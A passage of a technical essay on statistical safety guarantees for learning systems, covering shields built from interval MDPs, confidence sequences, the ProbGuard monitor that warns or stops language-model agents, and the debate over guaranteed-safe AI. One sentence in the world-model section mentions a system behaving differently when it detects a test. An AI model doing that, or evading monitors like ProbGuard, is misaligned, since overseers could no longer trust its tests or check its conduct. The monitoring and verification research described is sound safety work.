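The budget doesn't help if the system enters a state that was unreachable in the model, because the shield never assigned a budget to it. The shield should then use the action with the lowest worst-case failure probability, if it has one for that state, and record that the guarantee no longer applies. Stopping is an option only if the engineers have modelled it as an action with its own risk. A robot on a level floor can switch off its motors, but a drone that did so would fall.

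## Collecting more data and updating the safe set

A robust shield blocks any action whose worst-case failure probability is too high, so it can block a safe action just because there is too little data on it. The agent then never tries the action, and nobody collects the data that would show it is safe.

If the engineers give the robot an untried third speed, crawl, and know only that it leads either to "done" or to the edge, its interval for reaching the edge runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, crawling always leads to the edge, where the failure probability is 11.0% with the Clopper–Pearson intervals, so a memoryless shield with a 5% risk limit blocks crawling. More slow drives would narrow the other intervals but wouldn't unblock crawling, because even the observed frequencies give a failure probability of 5.2% at the edge. But if crawling really leads to the edge only 1% of the time,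 a robot that always crawls falls in about 0.05% of its jobs, compared with 0.26% for slow driving.

To escape this trap, the agent has to try something uncertain. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes two safety standards. General safe reinforcement learning requires only the final policy to be safe, while safe exploration requires every policy used during learning to be safe. A moving system may be unable to avoid an unsafe state if it waits until just before that state to stop.

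### Where the missing data can come from

Engineers can crash a robot in a simulator as often as they like to collect data. The resulting intervals estimate the simulator's transition probabilities, so they are valid for the real robot only if the two have the same probabilities.

Collecting data with a trusted policy, such as an older controller, adds no new risk. But the data contain no information about crawling if the old controller never crawled. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from such a policy and keeps learning in the real system, while requiring every episode to be safe.

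Optimistic exploration directs data collection toward what is unknown. Suilen and colleagues explore with the policy that would be best under the most favourable probabilities in the intervals, and compute a robust policy only as the output. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which two players move at the same time. Its algorithm solves a robust MDP to find joint actions that reach rarely tried state-action pairs even in the worst case. The paper's guarantee covers the strategies the algorithm returns. Neither method limits failures during learning.

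The agent can also ignore the shield occasionally. Brorholt and colleagues have it choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, with a probability of 5% at each step. An episode of 100 steps then has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of these random choices. When no safe policy is known, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines the risk to an initial phase. Each policy in that phase may exceed the safety constraint by at most d, so the total excess over t episodes is at most d × t. After that phase, every policy the agent runs is safe with high probability.

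A violation budget allows trials without breaking the limit. At r = 5%, crawling needs a budget of 11.0% and slow driving 1.1%, so the robot may crawl with a probability of 39% on its first drive if it takes the safest actions afterwards. Each job then stays within the limit even if crawling always leads to the edge. Eight planned crawls without a drift would lower the upper bound for reaching the edge to 45%, which is just enough for crawling to pass the memoryless test. (This gives crawling the same 1.67% error rate as the other intervals, so δ rises to 6.7%.)

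| Source of data | Guarantee for the real system during learning |
|---|---|
| Simulator | not needed, since the real system doesn't run |
| Trusted policy | as strong as the evidence for that policy |
| Expansion from a known safe region | yes, under assumptions about smoothness and transitions |
| Optimistic exploration | none |
| Unshielded trials | none, apart from a possible limit on the total violation |
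| Trials within a violation budget | yes, if the intervals are valid |

### Expanding from a known safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that each state has an unknown safety value that must stay above a threshold h. The agent gets a noisy measurement of this value when it visits the state. The value has a known Lipschitz constant L, so the agent can also use the measurement to bound the value at nearby states. If the lower confidence bound at one state is 10, L is 2 per metre and h is 4, every state within 3 metres is safe.

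The SafeMDP algorithm visits a new state only if it can get there and back through safe states. Among the safe states where a measurement could enlarge the safe set, it picks the most uncertain one, takes the shortest safe path to it, measures, and repeats. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every safely reachable state, up to a chosen accuracy.

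A test of SafeMDP used a model of Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, where a rover had to avoid steep slopes. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. Without the return condition, it soon got stuck.

The theorem doesn't cover this test, however. It requires confidence intervals that extend √β standard deviations on each side, with

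β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where B limits the complexity of the safety function, γ is the information gain and t counts the measurements. With γ = 10, t = 525 and δ = 0.05, √β is about 1,500. The test used β = 2, or 1.4 standard deviations, and the team says this choice aims at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

SafeMDP also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and has to learn which states are unsafe. In the staircase example, by contrast, we know that falling is a failure but not how likely it is, and there is no certain way back from the edge.

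Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) lets the safety values change over time. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random transitions, but the transition probabilities must be known and the agent must start in a set where some action is certain to be safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that the agent stays safe at all times with probability 1−δ and limits the length of the exploration phase. On a synthetic grid, its method expanded the safe set faster than an earlier method did, with much less computation.

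The safe set of an interval MDP can grow in a similar way if there is a known relationship between tried and untried actions. For example, if the engineers can show from the motor's design that crawling never drifts more often than slow driving, the upper bound of 10.0% for slow driving also applies to crawling, and crawling passes immediately.

### Why recomputed intervals lose their confidence level

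Recomputing the intervals with the same formula whenever new data arrive increases the chance that at least one of them excludes the true probability. A Clopper–Pearson interval with an error rate of 5% excludes it in at most 5% of experiments at one sample size chosen in advance. If the engineers recompute the interval after each of ten equal batches, at least one of the ten intervals excludes the true probability in about 19% of experiments, according to the normal approximation. With 50 batches, this rises to about 32%.

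*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for some true probability and any small enough error rate, an interval recomputed after every try is certain to exclude that probability at some point. The result covers any interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson's.

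Stopping as soon as the bound looks good enough causes the same problem. A learning agent does something similar without anyone intending it, because it tries an action less often after bad early results. The final number of tries then depends on the results, even if the engineers compute the interval only once.

The paper finds this error in most of the earlier work it surveys, including the Hoeffding version of Suilen and colleagues' method. The Hoeffding intervals of Brorholt and colleagues also have this error because they reuse a δ of 10% at every update.

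### Intervals that are valid at all times

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1−δ, all contain the true probability, however long the series runs. The engineers can therefore check the latest interval after every trial and stop whenever they like.

The simplest construction spreads the error rate over a fixed schedule of checks. The i-th check can get a share of 6/(π²i²), because these shares add up to one. The first check gets 61% of the error rate, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. If the engineers instead halve the share at each check and check after every 200 tries, Hoeffding's half-width never falls below 4.2 percentage points, however much data they collect.

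Another construction tests every candidate value q by betting against it. A gambler starts with a stake of one euro and, before each try, uses the earlier tries to predict the chance of a fall. After the try, the stake is multiplied by the predicted probability of what happened, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true value, the game is fair and, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ euros is at most δ. The interval consists of all values of q for which the stake has not yet reached 1/δ euros.

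The table compares upper bounds for the recover action if falls continue at 5%, with an error rate of 1.67%. The betting column uses a uniform prior for the predictions.

| Tries and falls | One planned calculation | Check every 200 tries | Betting, valid after every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 10 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 400 and 20 | 8.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| 2,000 and 100 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 7.3% |

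The first two columns use Clopper–Pearson intervals. After 200 tries each of slow and recover, the betting bound gives "always slow" a worst-case failure probability of 1.9%, compared with 1.1% from a single planned calculation and 2.9% from Hoeffding's fixed-sample intervals.

In the best constructions, the width after t tries is proportional to √((ln ln t + ln(1/δ))/t). A fixed-sample interval lacks the ln ln t term, which grows so slowly that it is only 2.6 after a million tries.

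The paper's most efficient method, the value test, uses bets against whole distributions of next states. It bounds the average in the Bellman equation directly and doesn't need to divide the error rate among the next states. The program first divides δ among the state-action pairs, then applies one sequence to each, so it can update the worst-case values after any sample.

The team compared 20 methods on 16 standard models, ten times each, and counted the samples needed to reach a given precision. On average, the value test needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model. The only earlier method the team considers sound needed 50 times as many as the best method, or about 38 times as many as the value test. Part of this difference comes from directing the sampling better. When the team used Clopper–Pearson intervals with squared shares in both the old and the new procedure,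 the new one needed roughly a third as many samples as the old one.

These results assume a known support. They also don't make learning safe, because the program deliberately explores unsafe states.

### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues offer a different rule for updating, which treats the current interval as if it summarised earlier tries. Each interval has two strengths, a low and a high number of imaginary tries, initially 5 and 10. After N new tries with k occurrences, each bound b becomes

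(m × b + k) / (m + N)

where m is the high strength if the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and the low strength if they conflict. Both strengths then grow by N.

For recover, the interval for the probability of a fall starts at 0.01% to 99.99%. Ten falls in 200 tries narrow it to 4.8% to 9.5%, about half the width of the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the next 200 tries contain 40 falls, the data conflict with the interval, and it moves to 12.3% to 14.7%. With two outcomes and these starting intervals, a conflict shifts the interval without widening it, though Suilen and colleagues write that a conflict can also widen an interval. Old data still count, so if recover now fails 20% of the time, the new interval is too low. Capping the strengths reduces the weight of old data.

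The intervals converge to the true probabilities if those stay fixed, but they have no confidence level at any finite sample size. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the error of the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so more data improve the estimate but make the interval more likely to miss the true probability. For a true probability of 20% and a single batch, the upper bound is too low in about 9% of experiments with 200 tries, 34% with 2,000 and 45% with 20,000.

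In six test problems, each repeated 100 times, the rule reached an optimal policy before the three other methods did. The predicted worst-case performance was usually, though not always, below the true performance.

### An adaptive shield in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues use these intervals by default in a shield that changes as the agent learns. The program is told which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, it recomputes the intervals and the shield from all the data so far, and the agent relearns under the new restrictions. The team ran 21 configurations, each 100 times, with a risk limit of 5% and a default lookahead of 100 steps.

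| Environment | States | Danger | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | holes near several goals | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | 202 | a rewarding but risky road | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | being dragged into a gravity well | 8.27 | 4.0% |

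Without a shield, the final policy in the gravity environment failed in 99.2% of episodes. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many failures during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. But the adaptive shield gives little protection in the first 1,000 episodes. With no data, almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly falls back on allowing any action close to the safest option, and many actions can look equally bad at that stage.

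The team compared three estimators: linearly updating intervals, Hoeffding intervals, and a single estimate for each probability. With each kind of interval, they tried a robust shield, which uses the worst case, and an optimistic shield, which uses the best case. With valid intervals, an optimistic shield never blocks an action that meets the limit, but it may allow many that don't. For example, it would allow the robot to crawl.

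Robust Hoeffding intervals need more data and sometimes stayed too wide. In the gravity environment, the final policy with these intervals never failed, but its reward was −2.56, compared with 8.27 for linearly updating intervals and 19.86 for the shield with the true probabilities. With single estimates, the agent in the antlion environment almost never left the area around its starting point.

In the aircraft environment, the robust shields didn't give the safest final policy. One of the less cautious estimators reached a failure rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.3% for the default. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and visits it often, which narrows the route's intervals. Its estimated worst case then looks better than that of a safer route with little data, so the shield keeps the agent on it. A staircase robot may likewise keep driving slowly because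 nobody has tested crawling, even if crawling is safer.

Randomly trying blocked actions can help an agent find better routes. An agent that explored only permitted actions missed better routes in the antlion and gravity environments, but the restriction made no significant difference in some other environments.

More frequent updates weren't always better. The final aircraft policy failed 12.9% of the time with an update every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000. The final gravity policy failed 0.0% of the time with an update every 250 episodes and 8.2% with an update every 2,000, but its reward was −2.32 with the more frequent updates and 12.92 with the less frequent ones.

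In gravity, a lookahead of more than 100 steps lowered the risk further, but also the reward:

| Lookahead | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 steps | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A lookahead of 100 steps already meets the 5% limit, so extending it to 200 loses most of the remaining reward to gain safety the user didn't ask for. In crossroads, 100 steps already removed the risk, and looking further ahead changed nothing. The failure rates in the other three environments changed by less than two percentage points between 6 and 200 steps. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead than that can't matter.

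### When to update and when to withdraw permission

Before learning starts, the engineers should fix the risk limit, δ, the list of possible transitions and the schedule for updates. Suilen and colleagues recompute whenever the count for some action or transition has doubled. This also works well with the shares described above if each action has its own schedule of 200, 400, 800 tries and so on. Going from 200 to about 200,000 tries takes only ten doublings.

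The log should contain every transition, including those that aren't on the list. Each entry should record the time, the version of the shield and whether the action was the agent's own choice, a random trial or the fallback. Leaving out aborted runs would bias the counts, since engineers are most likely to abort a run that is going badly.

At each update, the engineers can intersect the new intervals with all earlier ones. If the intervals form a confidence sequence, the intersection holds with the same confidence, and the worst-case failure probabilities cannot rise. A violation budget assigned under the old intervals therefore remains sufficient, so the engineers can install the new shield in the middle of a run.

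With this method, a permission never lapses because of bad luck. The engineers should withdraw permissions when they have reason to doubt the model: a transition occurs that isn't on the list, the intersection is empty, or they know that something about the robot or the floor has changed. A single fall isn't a reason to withdraw one, since a limit of 5% allows about 50 falls in 1,000 jobs.

Pooling counts can hide a change in the fall probability. If 10 falls in 200 tries are followed by 40 in the next 200, the interval for all 400 tries starts at about 8%, which is still compatible with the earlier upper bound of 10.4%. The interval for the second batch alone is 13.7% to 27.6%, entirely above that bound. The engineers should therefore reserve part of δ for testing each new batch separately. If a batch fails the test, they should either return to a policy that doesn't depend on the suspect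 counts or stop the robot, and then begin counting again.

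## Checking whether a claimed bound can be trusted

In the claim "failure probability at most 5%, with 95% confidence", the 95% is the confidence level of the uncertainty set, and the 5% is a bound that holds if the set contains the true transition probabilities. If the set doesn't contain them, the claim gives no bound on the failure probability.

Anyone who wants a single number for the next run has to count both risks. With a probability of at most 5%, the data were unlucky and the run may be certain to fail. Otherwise it fails at most 5% of the time. The total is

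0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

so the overall guarantee is 9.75%, not 5%. For the staircase robot, a bound of 1.1% with δ at 5% gives a total of 6.0%. If the engineers had set δ to 0.1% before seeing the same counts, the bound would have been 1.9% and the total only 2.0%.

A 95% confidence level is not the probability that a particular claim is true. Suppose a manufacturer tests 100 designs that all fail more than 5% of the time. Up to about five would be expected to pass by luck, and if the reviewer sees only those, every claim the reviewer sees is false. The reviewer should therefore ask how many designs and analyses the manufacturer tried before this one.

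The claim also needs a policy, a starting state and a horizon, because a risk per job adds up over many jobs.

### Assumptions outside the calculation

Even a perfect calculation relies on four assumptions that the confidence level doesn't cover.

| Assumption | Sign of trouble | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The state includes all relevant history | Outcomes depend on the previous step, the day or the place | Split the counts by these and compare |
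| The labels cover every kind of failure | Complaints or repairs after runs logged as successful | Have an outsider examine a random sample of those runs |
| The simulator matches the world | Real frequencies fall outside the simulated intervals | Repeat the most influential actions on the real system |
| The dynamics stay the same | Recent frequencies differ from older ones | Test each new batch separately |

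### Two floors merged into one state

Suppose the floor by the stairs is dry on 80% of days and wet on the other 20%, but the states in the robot's model don't record whether it is wet. The engineers try slow driving and recovering once a day on 200 randomly chosen days.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow driving leads to the edge | 2.5% | 15% | 5% |
| Recover ends in a fall | 2.5% | 15% | 5% |
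| Always slow, from the corridor, ends in a fall | 0.06% | 2.6% | 0.57% |

If the counts match the averages, the engineers see the same ten drifts and ten falls as before. The Clopper–Pearson interval of 2.0% to 10.0% contains the average rate of 5% but not the wet-floor rate of 15%, so the computed bound of 1.1% is less than half the true failure probability on a wet day.

The merged model is also wrong about the average day, giving 0.26% at the observed frequencies when the true average is 0.57%. The floor is wet 20% of the time overall but 60% of the time when a robot has just drifted, so the robot's next attempt to recover fails 10% of the time instead of 5%. The bound of 1.1% still covers the average, but only because the intervals are wide. More data would make the claim worse by narrowing them. With about 1,060 tries of each action, the bound would drop below 0.5% and be wrong even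 on average.

If somebody recorded the state of the floor, the problem is easy to find, because about six of the ten falls would come from the 40 wet days. If the floor made no difference, six or more falls would happen on wet days only about 0.5% of the time. Without such a record, the engineers can compare how often the recover action ends in a fall in separate tests (5%) and on first attempts during complete jobs (10%). In a Markov model the two rates would be the same.

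The reviewer can also ask for complete runs of the final policy. If 59 independent runs all succeed, the failure probability is at most 5% with 95% confidence, however the model defines its states. But the engineers have to sample the conditions for those runs at random from those the robot will face, and the result is again an average over wet and dry days.

### Missing labels, simulators and drift

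A robot may knock someone over before reaching its "done" state. If the model has no label for that failure, its probability intervals can't account for it. If an outside reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen runs logged as successful and finds no missed failures, then at 95% confidence, up to 1.0% of such runs could still contain one. That is almost as large as the robot's total bound of 1.1%.

When the data come from a simulator, small tests on the real system are weak evidence that the two agree. Suppose the simulator gives an upper bound of 10% on the probability of a fall, and the engineers reject the simulator if 11 or more of 50 real recoveries end in a fall. If the bound is correct, they will wrongly reject the simulator less than 1% of the time. But if the real rate is 15%, they will reject it only 12% of the time.

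The system itself can cause drift. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues consider an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. If other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, the test record no longer reflects the conditions the car drives in.

Monitoring can detect drift, but sometimes only after many accidents. If the fall rate at the edge rises to 20% and the engineers apply the same test to every 50 recoveries, each batch has a 42% chance of raising the alarm. By the time the alarm is raised, the robot will have fallen about 24 times on average. It is better to monitor milder events that come before a fall, such as wheel slips, and to give the claim an expiry date.

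### When every deployment is different

Schnitzer and colleagues treat each day as a separate environment with its own unknown transition probabilities, rather than merging wet and dry days. Their main example is a drone that flies to a target in changing wind. Their method first draws a number of environments from an unknown distribution, then collects runs in each.

The method uses one group of environments to find a policy and a second group of N environments only to check it. For each environment in the second group, it builds an interval MDP that contains the true model with probability at least 1−γ, and computes the policy's worst-case performance in that interval MDP. The lowest of the N results is the performance guarantee. By the theorem, with confidence 1−η, the probability of drawing a new environment in which the policy performs worse than this guarantee is at most ε.

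If the performance in every sampled environment were known exactly, ε would follow from a short calculation. If a share ε of all environments were worse than some level, N random draws would miss all of them with probability (1−ε)^N. Setting this equal to η gives

ε = 1 − η^(1/N)

or 1.5% for N = 300 and η = 1%. Because some of the interval MDPs may not contain the true model, the theorem allows for a few invalid results and counts them against the policy, which raises ε. With γ at 0.01%, the team reports 2.7%. (Solving the printed equation gives 2.2%, so the reported figure seems slightly conservative.)

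With 99% confidence, the drone's policy has a success probability of at least 71.0% in all but 2.7% of environments. In a test on 1,000 new environments, its success probability fell below 71.0% in only 0.3% of them. Users can discard the worst sampled environments, which may raise the guaranteed performance but also raises the risk that the policy falls short of it in a new environment.

| Environments discarded | Bound on the risk | Observed in new environments |
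|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

A single number has to include every layer, so the guaranteed chance of success for one flight on a new day is 0.99 × 0.973 × 0.71, or about 68%.

The risk bound limits how many environments can do worse than the guarantee, but not how much worse they can do. New environments must also come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a guarantee based on 300 summer days does not cover icy conditions. The experiments used up to a million simulated runs per environment, far more than anyone could fly with a real drone.

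The method also has a statistical problem because it uses the corrected Wilson interval, which can exclude the true probability too often at high confidence levels. Here γ is tiny even before the method divides it among thousands of transitions. If the interval MDPs excluded the true model 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, the same theorem would give a risk bound of about 6%. Clopper–Pearson intervals would avoid this problem.

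In an extended version of the paper, any procedure that gives a lower bound on performance with a known confidence can replace the interval MDP. One option is to count successes in complete runs over a fixed horizon, which requires no list of states and no Markov assumption within an environment. The task may also vary between environments. The same team's later work on shared parameters can narrow the intervals within one environment, but assumes the parameters are fixed.

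### Language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) applies a similar kind of analysis to language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose each action, usually from a text record of the task so far. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, called traces, and uses the chain to predict whether the agent will reach an unsafe state.

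First, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The answers together form the state. The program then counts transitions between these states and estimates each probability as

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where n_ij is the number of transitions from state i to state j, n_i is the number of all transitions from i, and k_i is the number of next states the expert considers possible. The added 1 keeps a possible but unseen transition from getting a probability of zero. During a task, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

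Wang and colleagues guarantee that, with enough traces, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1−δ. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. A driving system would need too many, so they use plain frequencies for it, which assign zero probability to unseen transitions. The guarantee then covers only the property being monitored and requires 185 to 1,016 traces.

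The experiments used 30 traces per household task or driving scenario, so none of the tested models has the guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. If 12 of 30 runs are unsafe, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 23% to 59%. Even with the guarantee, the true risk could be 15% when the estimate is 5%, because the permitted error is ten percentage points.

The monitor still reduced unsafe behaviour in simulated household tasks, where the agent ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini.

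| Response to predicted danger | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |

Warning the agent at 0.9 worked better than stopping it at 0.5 on both measures. Stopping at 0.9 was the safest option, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten.

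The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At θ = 0.3, the average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario, with no false alarms on safe runs. The longest average, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%.

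The household states are probably not Markov. In the paper's stove example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on, but the state records only whether that time has passed. If the limit is ten minutes, an agent that left one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, although the second is much closer to a violation. The driving version handles its deadlines better by including a countdown in the state. But a countdown wouldn't capture everything a language model has read, and two agents in the same state may be following very different instructions. As with the wet floor, grouping the traces by what happened earlier and comparing the next steps tests whether the states are Markov.

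It is also doubtful that the traces are representative. The language model ran at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly deterministic, so repeated runs of one task may be very similar and contain less information than 30 independent ones. The traces also come from an agent that received no warnings, and the agent may behave differently once the monitor adds text to the prompt. In MDP terms, a warning is an action for which there is no transition data. New traces are also necessary when the language model changes or when users start looking for prompts that cause trouble.

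ProbGuard therefore offers better evidence that its alarm is useful than that its estimates bound the probability of failure. To get a bound, the developers would have to replace the estimated probabilities with intervals, collect far more traces, and find states that pass the history test.

### The dispute over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems in critical roles should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. A safety analysis with an interval MDP is a small example, with the transition sets as the world model, the failure labels and risk limit as the specification, and a sound solver as the verifier.

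They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss serious failures, especially if opponents search for them or the system behaves differently when it detects a test. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Critics reply that building an adequate world model is the hard part. One proposed use is to prevent AI systems from helping to make dangerous DNA. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the modelling this requires amounts to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

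A model can be sound without being precise. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious model. She accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids.

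A critic who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted commented on her post. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect models that are both sound and informative. He also objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that it is needed. He asks for a working demonstration.

An interval MDP can always be made sound by letting every transition probability range from 0 to 1, but its upper bound on the probability of failure may then be 100%. The bound for the staircase robot is useful because its model has few states, each action was tried 200 times, and every job ends. Nobody has comparable counts for the effects of a chatbot's advice.

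Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. If ε is 0.1% and n is 100, this bound is 90.5%. The formula is correct, but someone still has to justify the 0.1%, which the critics doubt anyone can do in an open-ended setting.

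They also answer that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, because a reviewer can then test each assumption separately, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions are true. The guarantee can be worth the effort for a closed system with measured transitions. For a general-purpose agent, the developer should have to show that the model covers the agent's surroundings and still gives a bound below the risk limit.

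### A review checklist

1. Which policy, starting states and horizon does the bound cover, and what is the total once δ is included?
2. How many designs and analyses did the engineers try, and did they fix r and δ before seeing the data?
3. Do the intervals have a finite-sample guarantee, and does it survive repeated updating?
4. What evidence supports the list of possible transitions, or the value of p_min?
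5. Did the solver return a proven upper bound, or did it stop because the values barely changed?
6. If transitions share parameters, do any parameter values fit all the intervals?
7. Do the frequencies change when the engineers split them by earlier steps, day or place?
8. Has an outsider examined a random sample of the runs logged as successful?
9. How did the final policy do in complete runs on the real system, under conditions drawn from its actual use?
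10. Which observations would cancel the claim, who watches for them, and what does the system do then?
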